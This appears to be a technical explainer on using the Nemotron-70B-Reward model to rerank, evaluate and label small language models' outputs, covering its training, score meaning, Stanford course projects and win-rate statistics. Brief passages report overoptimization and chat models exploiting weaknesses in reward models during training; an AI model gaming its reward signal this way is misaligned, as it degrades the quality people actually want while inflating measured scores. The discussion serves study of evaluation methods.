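# Using a large reward model such as Nemotron-70B to rerank and evaluate the outputs of small language models

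## What it means to let a reward model judge a small model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, some better than others. A sampling setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary.

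A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. It is usually a language model with the last layer replaced so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, and they mostly use it to supply the training signal for chat models. Researchers who work with small language models also use large reward models in place of human raters.

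A common choice is Nemotron-70B-Reward, which the chip maker NVIDIA released in October 2024. The 70B stands for 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, it takes an English conversation of up to 4,096 tokens and returns a single number for the last answer. The number has no natural zero. A code sample in Stanford's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a 2025 project handout for the reinforcement learning course CS224R, prints −19.875 for a friendly reply about what to see in Paris. Both documents warn that scores rank answers to the same prompt only, so −19.875 here and −15 on some other question tell us nothing about which answer is better. (NVIDIA also released a chat model with nearly the same name, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. That one writes answers and does not score them.)

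A chat model can also act as a judge. The researcher shows it a question with one or two answers and asks for a grade or verdict, which the model writes out, often with reasons. The researcher can change the criteria by editing the instructions. Nemotron-70B-Reward takes no such instructions and gives no reasons. Training fixed its standard of quality, and it produces a score in a single pass over the text. The distinction is not sharp, because a researcher can also get a number from a chat model without having it write a verdict, such as the probability it gives to "yes" as the next word after "Is this answer correct?"

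### One prompt, three jobs

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Answer for a ten-year-old", and a small model writes four candidate answers. The scores and ratings below are invented.

| Candidate | Judge's score | Average human rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −21.0 | 6 |
| B | −17.5 | 7 |
| C | −24.5 | 3 |
| D | −19.0 | 8 |

When the reward model is used as a selector, its scores determine which candidate the user sees. Here the program returns B and discards the rest. This method, called best-of-n, samples n candidates y₁, …, yₙ for a prompt x, computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and returns the candidate with the highest score. It does not change the small model's parameters.

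As an evaluator, the judge scores the outputs of two systems to determine which system is better. Suppose a second version of the small model, after some extra training, answers the same prompt and scores −18.0. If each system writes one answer and the original writes A, the new version wins this prompt. Its win rate is the share of prompts it wins over several hundred. The result depends on how many answers each system may write, though. If the original had been allowed its best of four, B would have beaten the new version's answer.

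As a labeller, the judge produces training data. The researcher labels B as the preferred answer and C as the rejected one, collects a few hundred or a few thousand such pairs, and trains the small model to make answers like B more likely and answers like C less likely. After training, the small model answers without the judge.

In all three jobs the score is a proxy reward, a number people act on because what they care about, the gold reward, is too expensive to measure each time. In the table, the gold reward is the human rating. The raters liked D best, but best-of-n returned B. Selection still helped, since B's rating of 7 beat the four candidates' average of 6, but this was only half the gain that choosing D would have given. Researchers never have a perfect gold reward in real experiments, so they use a panel of people, an answer key, or a stronger model held in reserve.

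To find out whether selection or training helped, a researcher needs a held-out evaluator, meaning a human or machine judge that played no part in either. The selecting judge's own scores aren't enough, because the highest of four scores is never below their average, even if the scores are random. Selecting hard enough on a proxy reward can also lower the gold reward, an effect researchers call overoptimization.

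### Why researchers do it, and what it costs

Good human ratings take a long time to set up. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), a team at DeepMind tested paid contractors against the researchers' own judgments, kept those who agreed on at least 85% of a set of check questions, and added more raters during the project. The raters compared pairs of answers, the team trained new models on the results, and the raters then judged the new models' answers. The team went through this cycle four times for short factual answers and twice more for longer ones. A student with a ten-week project cannot do that, but can call a hosted reward model with a few lines of code.

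Reranking is also appealing because sampling a small model takes little compute, and several samples often include a better answer than a single try gives. A 2026 project from the Stanford course measured this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target and a program can check the result. After its first round of training, the half-billion-parameter model solved 31.6% of puzzles on a single try. Given 16 tries, it found at least one correct solution for 74.0% of puzzles, which is the accuracy a perfect selector would reach by choosing among those tries.

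The judge uses far more computation than the small model. As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, which is 1 billion operations for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 140 billion for one with 70 billion. With a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 300, the small model needs about 0.4 trillion operations to write the answer, and the judge needs about 56 trillion to score it. Scoring one candidate therefore takes as much arithmetic as writing 140 of them, and in a best-of-4 system the judge accounts for over 99% of the total. The gap in waiting time is narrower, because the judge reads all the tokens at once while the small model must write them in sequence. The judge also needs much more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the small model fits in 1 gigabyte of memory while the judge needs 140, and NVIDIA's serving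 example spreads it over eight GPUs.

By the same arithmetic, a 70B chat model could write the answer itself with about as much compute as a 70B judge needs to score one candidate. Best-of-4 with that judge takes roughly four times as much. This is hard to justify for serving users unless the small model has a skill the large one lacks. It makes more sense when the small model is the object of study, or when the judge labels a dataset once. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) draws the same distinction between training, where the compute for a large reward model is used once and recouped through later use, and guided decoding, where a scorer steers each answer as the model writes it and the compute grows with the number of completions explored.

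Students bear little of this cost because NVIDIA pays it. The Stanford handout points them to a hosted copy of the judge with 100,000 free calls. NVIDIA's hosting page, *llama-3.1-nemotron-70b-reward*, still listed a free endpoint in 2026.

### Where the idea came from

*RoBoN* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) calls best-of-n a widely used technique and notes that traditionally one model writes all the candidates. The components go back to OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, in which people compared pairs of summaries and a reward model learned to predict their choices. In 2021, OpenAI applied the approach to question answering with WebGPT, a system that used a search engine.

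DeepMind's GopherCite, built by Menick and colleagues, followed in March 2022 and already used the modern procedure. The system sends the user's question to Google Search and collects the top documents. It then samples more answers than there are documents, each drawing on one document and including a supporting quotation. A reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Human raters did the final grading and found the answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of the questions that the reward model rated least promising, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

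Two things have changed since GopherCite. Its generator had 280 billion parameters, so this was not a case of a large model supervising a small one. DeepMind also trained the reward model on its own raters' comparisons of GopherCite's answers, whereas someone who uses Nemotron-70B-Reward today relies on a model trained on other people's judgments of other models' answers. Reusing a reward model this way became practical only with broader training data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) distinguishes OpenAI's summary comparisons, which cover a single task, from later general-purpose datasets that can teach a model about ordinary requests of all kinds.

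### The Stanford course projects

The best record of the practice at small scale comes from CS224R, a Stanford course. In 2025 it required everyone who took the default project to start from Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, an open model with half a billion parameters that was not trained to follow instructions. Most students first trained it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For grading, Stanford recommended sampling one answer from the trained model and one from a reference model, scoring both with Nemotron-70B-Reward, counting a 1 if the trained model's score was higher, and averaging over prompts. A private leaderboard served as the held-out evaluator.

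One student project used Nemotron-70B-Reward both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting model. The DPO-trained model wrote two answers to each of 400 prompts, the frozen reward model scored them, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one. The student then ran DPO again on those 400 pairs. When the same reward model scored the results, the new model beat the old one on 53.7% of prompts and the supervised model on 56.4%. Both gains are modest, and the smaller one is less certain than the project reports. The project gives it a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 56.8%, which is about what 1,000 prompts would produce. The test used 400 prompts, for which the usual formula gives roughly 49% to 59%, a range that includes no improvement.

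The model from the second round of labelling and training beat the first-round model on 57.0% of prompts. It beat a first-round model trained for longer on the old pairs on only 51.9%, so the new labels may have added little. Leaderboard scores could have settled the question but did not arrive in time. In one example, the models had to sort five numbers and name the last. The old model confusedly added the numbers and answered 191. The new model correctly answered 89, although it made a sorting mistake by putting 34 before 7.

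*Adaptive Test Time Compute for RL Fine Tuning*, by Chen, Luo and Wattal, uses the reward model to choose among three candidates per prompt. For a question on the Treaty of Versailles, the candidates scored −25.75, −20.875 and −26.125, so the system returned the second. On average, best-of-3 raised the untrained base model's score from −25.96 to −20.35 and the DPO-trained model's from −23.38 to −20.25. (The abstract reports different figures, between −0.9 and −0.5, which do not fit the scale of the individual scores.) Selection nearly erased the gap between the two models, at least as measured by this reward model. Chen and colleagues left reranking out of their leaderboard entry because they learned that the rules did not allow choosing among several generations.

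Another pair of students did submit a reranked system to the leaderboard, so their results are more informative. Their DPO model beat their supervised model on 62.0% of prompts. When it returned the best of four candidates, as scored by Nemotron-70B-Reward, its win rate under the same judge rose to 93.5%. Much of that rise is automatic, because a system that returns its best of four candidates beats an identical system that returns only one 80% of the time. The leaderboard score rose from 0.115 to 0.200. Some of the gain therefore held up under an evaluator that had not selected the responses, though one pair of scores is not enough to tell how much. A third team, which chose among three or five candidates, reported that its win rate against the base model rose from 90% to 95%, again with the same model selecting and judging the responses.

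These percentages can't be compared across projects because the reference models differ. The handout suggested Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct, which already follows instructions, but several teams used the base model without fine-tuning, which is easier to beat. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning beat their reference on 94.5% of prompts in one project and 43.8% in another.

One team used Nemotron-70B-Reward only as an evaluator, comparing five training methods on 1,000 prompts. ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training in one step, ranked first on both the reward model's scores and the leaderboard. But the two measures ranked two versions of the DPO model in opposite order. By the reward model's scores, the later version had a 63.5% win rate over the base model and the earlier version 58.6%, while on the leaderboard the later version scored 0.0625 and the earlier one 0.1575.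 The team suspected answer length was the reason, since the later version had trained on shorter texts. They had some evidence for this, because the earlier version's leaderboard score fell from 0.1575 to 0.065 when they raised its output limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens.

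## How Nemotron-70B-Reward was trained and what its score means

The Stanford students used scores such as −20.875 to choose which answer to return and to decide which model had won. The meaning of such a score depends on whose judgments NVIDIA collected and how it turned them into a number. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes both in detail.

Nemotron-70B-Reward came out of NVIDIA's comparison of two ways to train a reward model. In one, people rate each answer on a scale and the model learns to predict the ratings. In the other, people choose which of two answers they prefer and the model learns to score that one higher. Nobody knew which worked better, because no public dataset had both kinds of judgment for the same answers. NVIDIA had already released a set of ratings, HelpSteer2, so it published preferences for the same answers and compared the two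 methods. They performed about equally well, but using one after the other worked better than using either alone, and Nemotron-70B-Reward was trained that way.

### The preference data

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. The prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to make public. Annotators hired through the data company Scale AI first rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then compared the two answers and chose whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither was valid. The team left out a "both equally good" option so that annotators would look for small differences. Three to five annotators judged each pair independently.

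Under the guidelines, annotators were to value, in order, following the instructions, factual correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a list marked with lower-case letters starting from "d", and one answer is "much better" because the other uses capitals and gets respiration wrong. Annotators explained each choice in writing, and the team used a language model to classify the explanations. About 61% discussed correctness or completeness, 24% discussed length, and 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. A high score from Nemotron-70B-Reward therefore predicts what paid annotators would prefer under these rules, on the kind of request people sent to ChatGPT in its first months.

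The annotators often disagreed, and the team cleaned the data in three steps. With preferences coded from −3 to 3, it first kept the three annotations of each pair that were closest together and averaged them. It then dropped the 10% of pairs whose three remaining annotations spanned more than two points. For example, a pair annotated −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Finally, it dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose average rounded to zero, as it does for −1, −1 and 1. That left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation.

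The team measured agreement between annotators with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw annotations, 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. Much of that rise is automatic, because keeping only the annotations closest to each other necessarily increases agreement. The final figure describes how consistent the training labels are, while 0.489 is a better measure of how well people agree about an ordinary pair of answers.

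The filtering improved results on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's result is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score, averaged over four categories. Putting the high-disagreement pairs back lowered a model's result from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the annotations instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. But the pairs that split the annotators are missing from the training data, and such pairs are probably common in reranking, where one small model has written all the candidates. When two candidates score almost the same, little in the training data supports the choice between them.

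### From a language model to a score

The team started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. At every token, such a model computes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that encodes the text up to that point. A reward model uses the vector h at the token that marks the end of the answer, when the network has processed the whole conversation. A linear layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

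r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. Training adjusts w and b, along with the network's parameters, to minimize a quantity called the loss. The score's meaning depends on which loss is used.

For ratings, the loss is the squared error. If annotators gave an answer a helpfulness of s, the loss is

L = (r(x, y) − s)²

so the model learns to output numbers on the annotators' own scale, where 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful.

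For preferences, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss. Let Δ = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) be the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. The sigmoid function σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) turns this gap into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that a person prefers the first answer. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δ)

It is near zero when the preferred answer is far ahead, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and large when the rejected answer leads.

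This loss ignores how strong the preference was. The team had that information, as a magnitude m of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and tried two ways to use it. The margin version, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap, so the preferred answer has to lead by more than m before the loss becomes small. The scaled version is the team's own and multiplies the loss by m:

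Margin: L = −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: L = −m log σ(Δ)

Scaling has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the data three times. The paper works out all three losses for a range of cases, four of which show the difference:

| Gap Δ | Strength m | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right order) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 (right order) | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 (wrong order) | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
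| −3 (wrong order) | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the second row, the model ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores is smaller than the margin set by the annotators' preference. The margin loss is 2.13, the same as in the third row, where the order is wrong. With scaling, a correct order always has a lower loss than the wrong order for the same strength of preference and size of gap. The loss is highest for the worst mistake, which is reversing a pair that annotators thought was clear.

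### The recipe NVIDIA released

The team trained each variant on the same Llama model and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
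| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

The preferences seem to add information that the ratings lack. When the team converted the old ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the model scored 92.9, no better than with regression alone. Annotators also had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had equal helpfulness ratings.

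The last step, extrapolation, uses no data. It takes the parameters θ₀ of the regression model and the parameters θ₁ of the model after the preference stage, and continues in the same direction:

θ = θ₀ + 1.52 (θ₁ − θ₀)

A factor of 1 would reproduce the second model. With the factor of 1.52 used for the released model, a parameter that moved from 0.20 to 0.30 during the preference stage ends up at 0.352. The team found 1.52 by searching factors from 1.1 to 2.0, then a finer grid around the best one.

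The 0.4-point gain from this step is not strong evidence that the step helped. The sampling error of one RewardBench result at this level is about half a point, the search covered nearly thirty factors, and the team also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of its models. After the team submitted the paper, the benchmark's maintainer pointed out that 42 training prompts shared seven consecutive words with benchmark prompts. Many of these overlaps were only common openings such as "I want you to act as a novelist", and retraining without the 42 prompts lowered the result from 93.7 to 93.3.

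The preference stage made only one pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 128, about 53 updates, because a second pass caused overfitting. The training took the equivalent of 8 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Because this training was so short, most of the reward model's ability to judge answers must come from the Llama model, which already scored 84.0 on RewardBench when researchers prompted it to compare answers.

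### What the number means

After the regression stage, a score of 3 meant "mostly helpful". The preference stage and the extrapolation changed the scores so that they no longer fit that scale. On RewardBench answers, the released model's scores ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse answer in its pair.

The reason is in the loss, which depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose we add some amount c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x:

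[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same number to both scores doesn't change it. A model that gives ten extra points to every answer about cooking therefore fits the preference data exactly as well as one that does not. This is why scores for different prompts can't be compared.

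A researcher can use the scores to keep the best of ten answers to each prompt, but not to clean a dataset by deleting everything below −20, since that might remove good answers to some prompts and keep bad answers to others. Wang and colleagues recommend the regression type of reward model for such filtering. The same problem affects any system that, like GopherCite, declines to answer when the best score is low. Before using this reward model in such a system, developers would have to show that its low scores indicate bad answers across different questions.

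The Bradley-Terry loss converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. If that probability is accurate, a gap of 1 would mean that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer (σ(1) = 0.73), a gap of 2 would mean 88%, and a gap of 3 would mean 95%. In the Treaty of Versailles example from the Stanford project, the winner led the runner-up by 4.875, which would be a 99% preference, and the two losing candidates were 0.375 apart, which would be 59%.

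For this model those percentages are not reliable. One reason is the scaling by m. Imagine a large group of similar pairs in which a share p of annotators prefer answer A, with average strength m₁, and the rest prefer B, with average strength m₂. The scaled loss is smallest when

σ(Δ) = p m₁ / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₂)

If 70% of people prefer A with strength 2 and 30% prefer B with strength 1, the formula gives 1.4 / 1.7, or 82%, for A. It gives the true 70% only when both groups feel equally strongly. The filtering also raises the percentages, because the team removed the pairs on which people disagreed most.

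Extrapolation distorts the scores further. If scores changed in proportion to the parameters, which is only roughly true, a pair with a gap of 0.5 after regression and 1.5 after the preference stage would end with a gap of 0.5 + 1.52 × 1.0 = 2.02. The implied preference would rise from 82% to 88% with no new human judgments.

Both effects can also change which candidate wins, because neither stretches all the gaps equally. If 40% of people prefer A with strength 2 and 60% prefer B with strength 1, the formula gives 0.8 / 1.4, or 57%, so minimizing the loss would give A the higher score although most people prefer B. Extrapolation can also reverse the order of a pair. Under the same assumption as before, a gap that shrinks from 1 to 0.2 during the preference stage ends at 1 + 1.52 × (−0.8) = −0.22.

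To get probabilities, a researcher can collect human preferences between their own model's answers and fit the constant T in σ(Δ / T) to those preferences.

The scores are also coarse. Every individual score quoted so far from the Stanford material is a multiple of 0.125, which is the spacing between neighbouring values from 16 to 32 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The server probably computes in that format. Two different answers can tie, so a program that compares them needs a rule for ties.

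### Practical limits

The 4,096-token limit covers the whole conversation, including the prompt and any earlier turns, so a small model that writes long reasoning before its answer can easily exceed it. NVIDIA's hosting page warns that the model may not work in languages other than English, and lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the training data excluded coding and non-English prompts, and the conversation before the answer averaged only 711 characters. Scores for code, or for questions about long documents, therefore depend on the reward model generalizing beyond its training data.

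The reward model scores each answer in a separate pass. This prevents the order of the candidates from affecting the result, which can happen when a chat model compares two answers side by side. Scoring four candidates takes four passes and gives a complete ranking.

NVIDIA's model card suggests a script for scoring a file of conversations and notes that it rounds each score to a whole number from 0 to 4. Rounding suited earlier regression models, but most scores from Nemotron-70B-Reward are far below zero, so the script would give nearly every answer a 0 and erase the ranking. The card says to comment out two lines of code to get the original scores.

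### The newer models in the family

NVIDIA has since released several successors. Some are scalar models that output a number directly, like the 2024 one. The others are generative reward models, which write out reasoning before giving a score or ranking.

| Model | Released | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | October 2024 | English conversation, up to 4,096 tokens | One score, no fixed range |
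| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | June 2025 | English conversation, up to 4,096 tokens | One score, no fixed range |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Multilingual | 2025 | Conversation, with training data in 13 languages other than English | One score, no fixed range |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle | October 2025 | Conversation and a principle, such as "correctness" | One score, positive for "yes" |
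| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM | June 2025 | English conversation with one or two answers | Reasoning, then a whole-number score |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | December 2025, new version March 2026 | Conversation and two answers | Reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, a ranking from 1 to 6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-GenRM | June 2026 | Conversation, two answers and optional principles | Reasoning, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, a ranking from 1 to 6 |

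The direct successor, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, is dated 27 June 2025 (NVIDIA, *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward*, 2025). NVIDIA trained it from a newer Llama model with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, using about 32,000 comparisons covering general requests, science and code. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, and the code annotators had worked as software engineers. NVIDIA trained the multilingual version on a separate set of about 8,000 comparisons in languages including Chinese and Indonesian.

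The principle-following version addresses a weakness of all single-score judges, which is that nobody can tell what quality a score reflects. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that people like answers for different reasons. The top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. They had a language model extract principles from annotators' written feedback, each with a yes or no for whether the answer met it and a supporting quotation. They kept only principles that the other annotators of the same answer had also raised in similar words, which cut the number from 1.2 million to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases.

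The resulting model evaluates whether a response satisfies a given principle. Its score is the raw output for the token "Yes" minus the raw output for "No". In NVIDIA's (2025) example, the prompt is "What is 1+1?" and the principle is correctness. The answer 2 scores 4.875 and the answer 3 scores −4.875. Unlike the 2024 model's score, this one has a natural zero, where the model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability.

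### Scalar and generative judges

NVIDIA had good reason to choose a scalar model in 2024. Wang and colleagues also trained models to compare two answers in writing by imitating the annotators' explanations, but these scored only 88.1 on RewardBench. Training on the verdict alone, "1" or "2", raised the score to 90.0.

A year later, generative reward models were outperforming scalar ones. NVIDIA (2025) describes the 49B model as writing a reasoning trace before an integer score. The team trained it by letting it write its own reasoning and using reinforcement learning to reward good judgments. This worked when they started from a model that already reasoned before answering, but not when they started from an ordinary chat model. On the two benchmarks that *HelpSteer3-Preference* uses, the best generative models beat the best scalar models by one to two points, and by three to five when the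 team averaged the scores from 32 separate attempts.

The extra accuracy takes more time. The same paper estimates that one generative judgment takes over 100 times as much compute as a scalar score, reasoning that a scalar score takes as much as generating one token while a written judgment may take hundreds. The difference in total operations is smaller, because both models also have to read the text. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, a 70B scalar model uses 56 trillion operations to read a 400-token conversation. A generative model of the same size that reads the same text and then writes 600 tokens uses 2.5 times as many, or 140 trillion. But it writes those tokens one after another, so the wait is much longer.

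The later models are bigger and always compare two answers. NVIDIA (2025) says it used the first Qwen-based version to help train its Nemotron 3 Nano chat model. For the March 2026 version, NVIDIA (2026) lists a limit of 128,000 tokens and training data that includes votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. This version ranks answers using the same six verdicts that annotators chose between in 2024, from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no option for a tie.

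NVIDIA built the largest judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, because smaller judges were not good enough for training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as chat models become more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one. Reasoning reduced the problem, but many failures remained. A user can give the judge several principles, and it scores the answers on each before reaching an overall verdict. NVIDIA (2026) lists a limit of one million tokens, support for ten languages, and a minimum of 16 H100 GPUs or 8 of the larger H200s.

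These paired judges are awkward for reranking. Comparing every pair among four candidates takes six judgments, and among sixteen it takes 120. A knockout tournament needs only three or fifteen, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. The individual scores don't solve this, because a five-point scale can't give sixteen candidates distinct scores. These judges are better suited to evaluation, where a researcher compares two answers to each of a few hundred prompts and can use the written reasons to check the verdicts.

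### Whether to use the 2024 model now

Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward is the better default for a new project on its own hardware. It takes the same input, has the same number of parameters and costs the same per answer, but is more accurate on both newer benchmarks (79.9% against 70.7% on one, 73.7% against 66.9% on the other).

The 2024 model is still useful, though. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tested three of the scalar judges by using each to train the same Llama chat model with reinforcement learning. The chat model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts graded by GPT-4, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the 2025 English judge, 80.7 with the 2024 judge and 69.8 with the multilingual judge. The multilingual judge produced the smallest gain even though it scored highest of the three on one of the accuracy benchmarks, so testing a judge on the intended task is more reliable than going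 by its benchmark ranking.

There are two good reasons to stay with the 2024 model. It allows comparison with earlier work that used it, since scores and win rates from different judges are not interchangeable, and a student without eight GPUs can use NVIDIA's hosted copy. The 2025 model is not a fully independent check on answers selected with the 2024 one. Both started from Llama chat models, and Scale AI's annotators labelled the preference data for both under closely related guidelines, so the two judges probably share some mistakes.

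## Comparing two models with the judge's scores

Nemotron-70B-Reward scores one answer at a time, so a researcher has to combine many scores to conclude that model A beats model B. Researchers usually start with a set of prompts that neither model trained on. Each model answers every prompt once, with the same temperature, output limit and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). The judge scores each answer, and the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and summarizes the differences.

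Matching the two models' generation settings matters because the settings can affect the result as much as the choice of model, as the Stanford team found when it doubled its output limit. Identical settings can still be unfair, since one model may work best at a lower temperature than the other. The researcher can then tune each model's settings on a separate set of prompts and report them.

### Win rates and mean differences

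Here are invented scores for two models on six prompts.

| Prompt | A's score | B's score | A − B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add two numbers | −4.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 | A |
| 2. Plan a day in Paris | −18.0 | −19.5 | +1.5 | A |
| 3. Write a short email | −12.5 | −13.0 | +0.5 | A |
| 4. Write a poem | −21.0 | −20.0 | −1.0 | B |
| 5. Suggest a recipe | −15.5 | −17.5 | +2.0 | A |
| 6. Summarize an article | −32.0 | −14.0 | −18.0 | B |

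A wins four prompts out of six, a win rate of 67%. Yet its mean score difference is −2.33, which suggests that B is better. The two measures conflict because of prompt 6, where A repeated one sentence until it reached the output limit. Without that prompt, A leads by an average of 0.8.

A failure like that is a real fault, but the score gives it too much weight. The Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.0025 when the preferred answer leads by 6, and it can't fall below zero, so training has almost no influence on whether a clear win ends up as a gap of 6 or 18. A mean still counts the gap of 18 three times as much as the gap of 6, with little basis for doing so.

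The win rate has the opposite weakness, because it counts a lead of 0.125 as much as a lead of 18. The median difference, +0.75 here, is a useful second figure because one extreme score can't move it far. A researcher can also convert each gap to a probability with σ(Δ / T), where T is the constant fitted to human preferences, and average the results. With T = 1, the average for the table is 55%. The answers with the largest gaps are worth reading whichever summary the researcher reports, since those gaps often come from a bug or a cut-off answer.

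Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats them equally, whereas the Stanford handout's rule counts a tie against the trained model. Ties are fairly rare with a scalar reward model but common with a chat model that grades answers one by one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of similar candidates. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%.

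### Why both models need the same prompts

Scores are comparable only within a prompt, so a model's average score means nothing by itself. Suppose A had answered only prompts 1 and 3 in the table, and B only prompts 2 and 4. A would average −8.25 and B −19.75, so A would seem to lead by 11.5 points. If they had swapped prompts, A would average −19.5 and B −9.0, so B would seem to lead by 10.5 points, even though every answer in the table stayed the same.

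Real scores differ across prompts by similar amounts. In a code sample from NVIDIA, the answer "1+1=3" scores −4.28, above the −19.875 that the friendly reply about Paris received. A model tested on easy arithmetic could get every answer wrong and still average higher than a good model tested on travel advice. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers to each one removes this problem.

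Pairing would help even if scores were comparable across prompts, because it removes the variance between prompts. In Landesberg's data, this was 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, and the other 26% was between answers to the same prompt. If the two models' answers vary independently around each prompt's average, a paired comparison of mean scores is as precise as an unpaired one with nearly four times as many prompts (1 / 0.26 = 3.8).

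### How certain is a win rate?

Suppose A wins 58% of 200 prompts. The standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.035

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 51% to 65%. A is probably ahead under this judge, but the lead could be very small. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. If A's true win rate were 53%, a researcher would need about 2,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes 50%.

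The number of prompts matters here, not the number of comparisons. If each model writes five answers to each of 200 prompts, the researcher has 1,000 pairs, but the five pairs from one prompt tend to favor the same model. The bootstrap accounts for this if each draw keeps all the answers to a prompt together. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also advises keeping each prompt's answers together when comparing models.

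This interval reflects only the random variation from sampling prompts and answers. With a million prompts, it would shrink almost to nothing around the judge's preference, which may differ from what people prefer.

### From the judge's win rate to people's

If we know how often the judge is wrong, we can estimate what people would have said. Suppose the judge picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it, and let h be the share of prompts on which people prefer A. The judge picks A in 70% of those cases, and by mistake in 30% of the others:

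p = 0.70h + 0.30(1 − h) = 0.30 + 0.40h

Solving for h with p = 0.58 gives

h = (0.58 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.70

So the judge's 58% implies that people prefer A on 70% of prompts. A's true lead is larger than the judge's win rate suggests because symmetric errors pull any win rate towards 50%. Dividing by 0.40 also makes the interval 2.5 times as wide, so it runs from about 53% to 87%.

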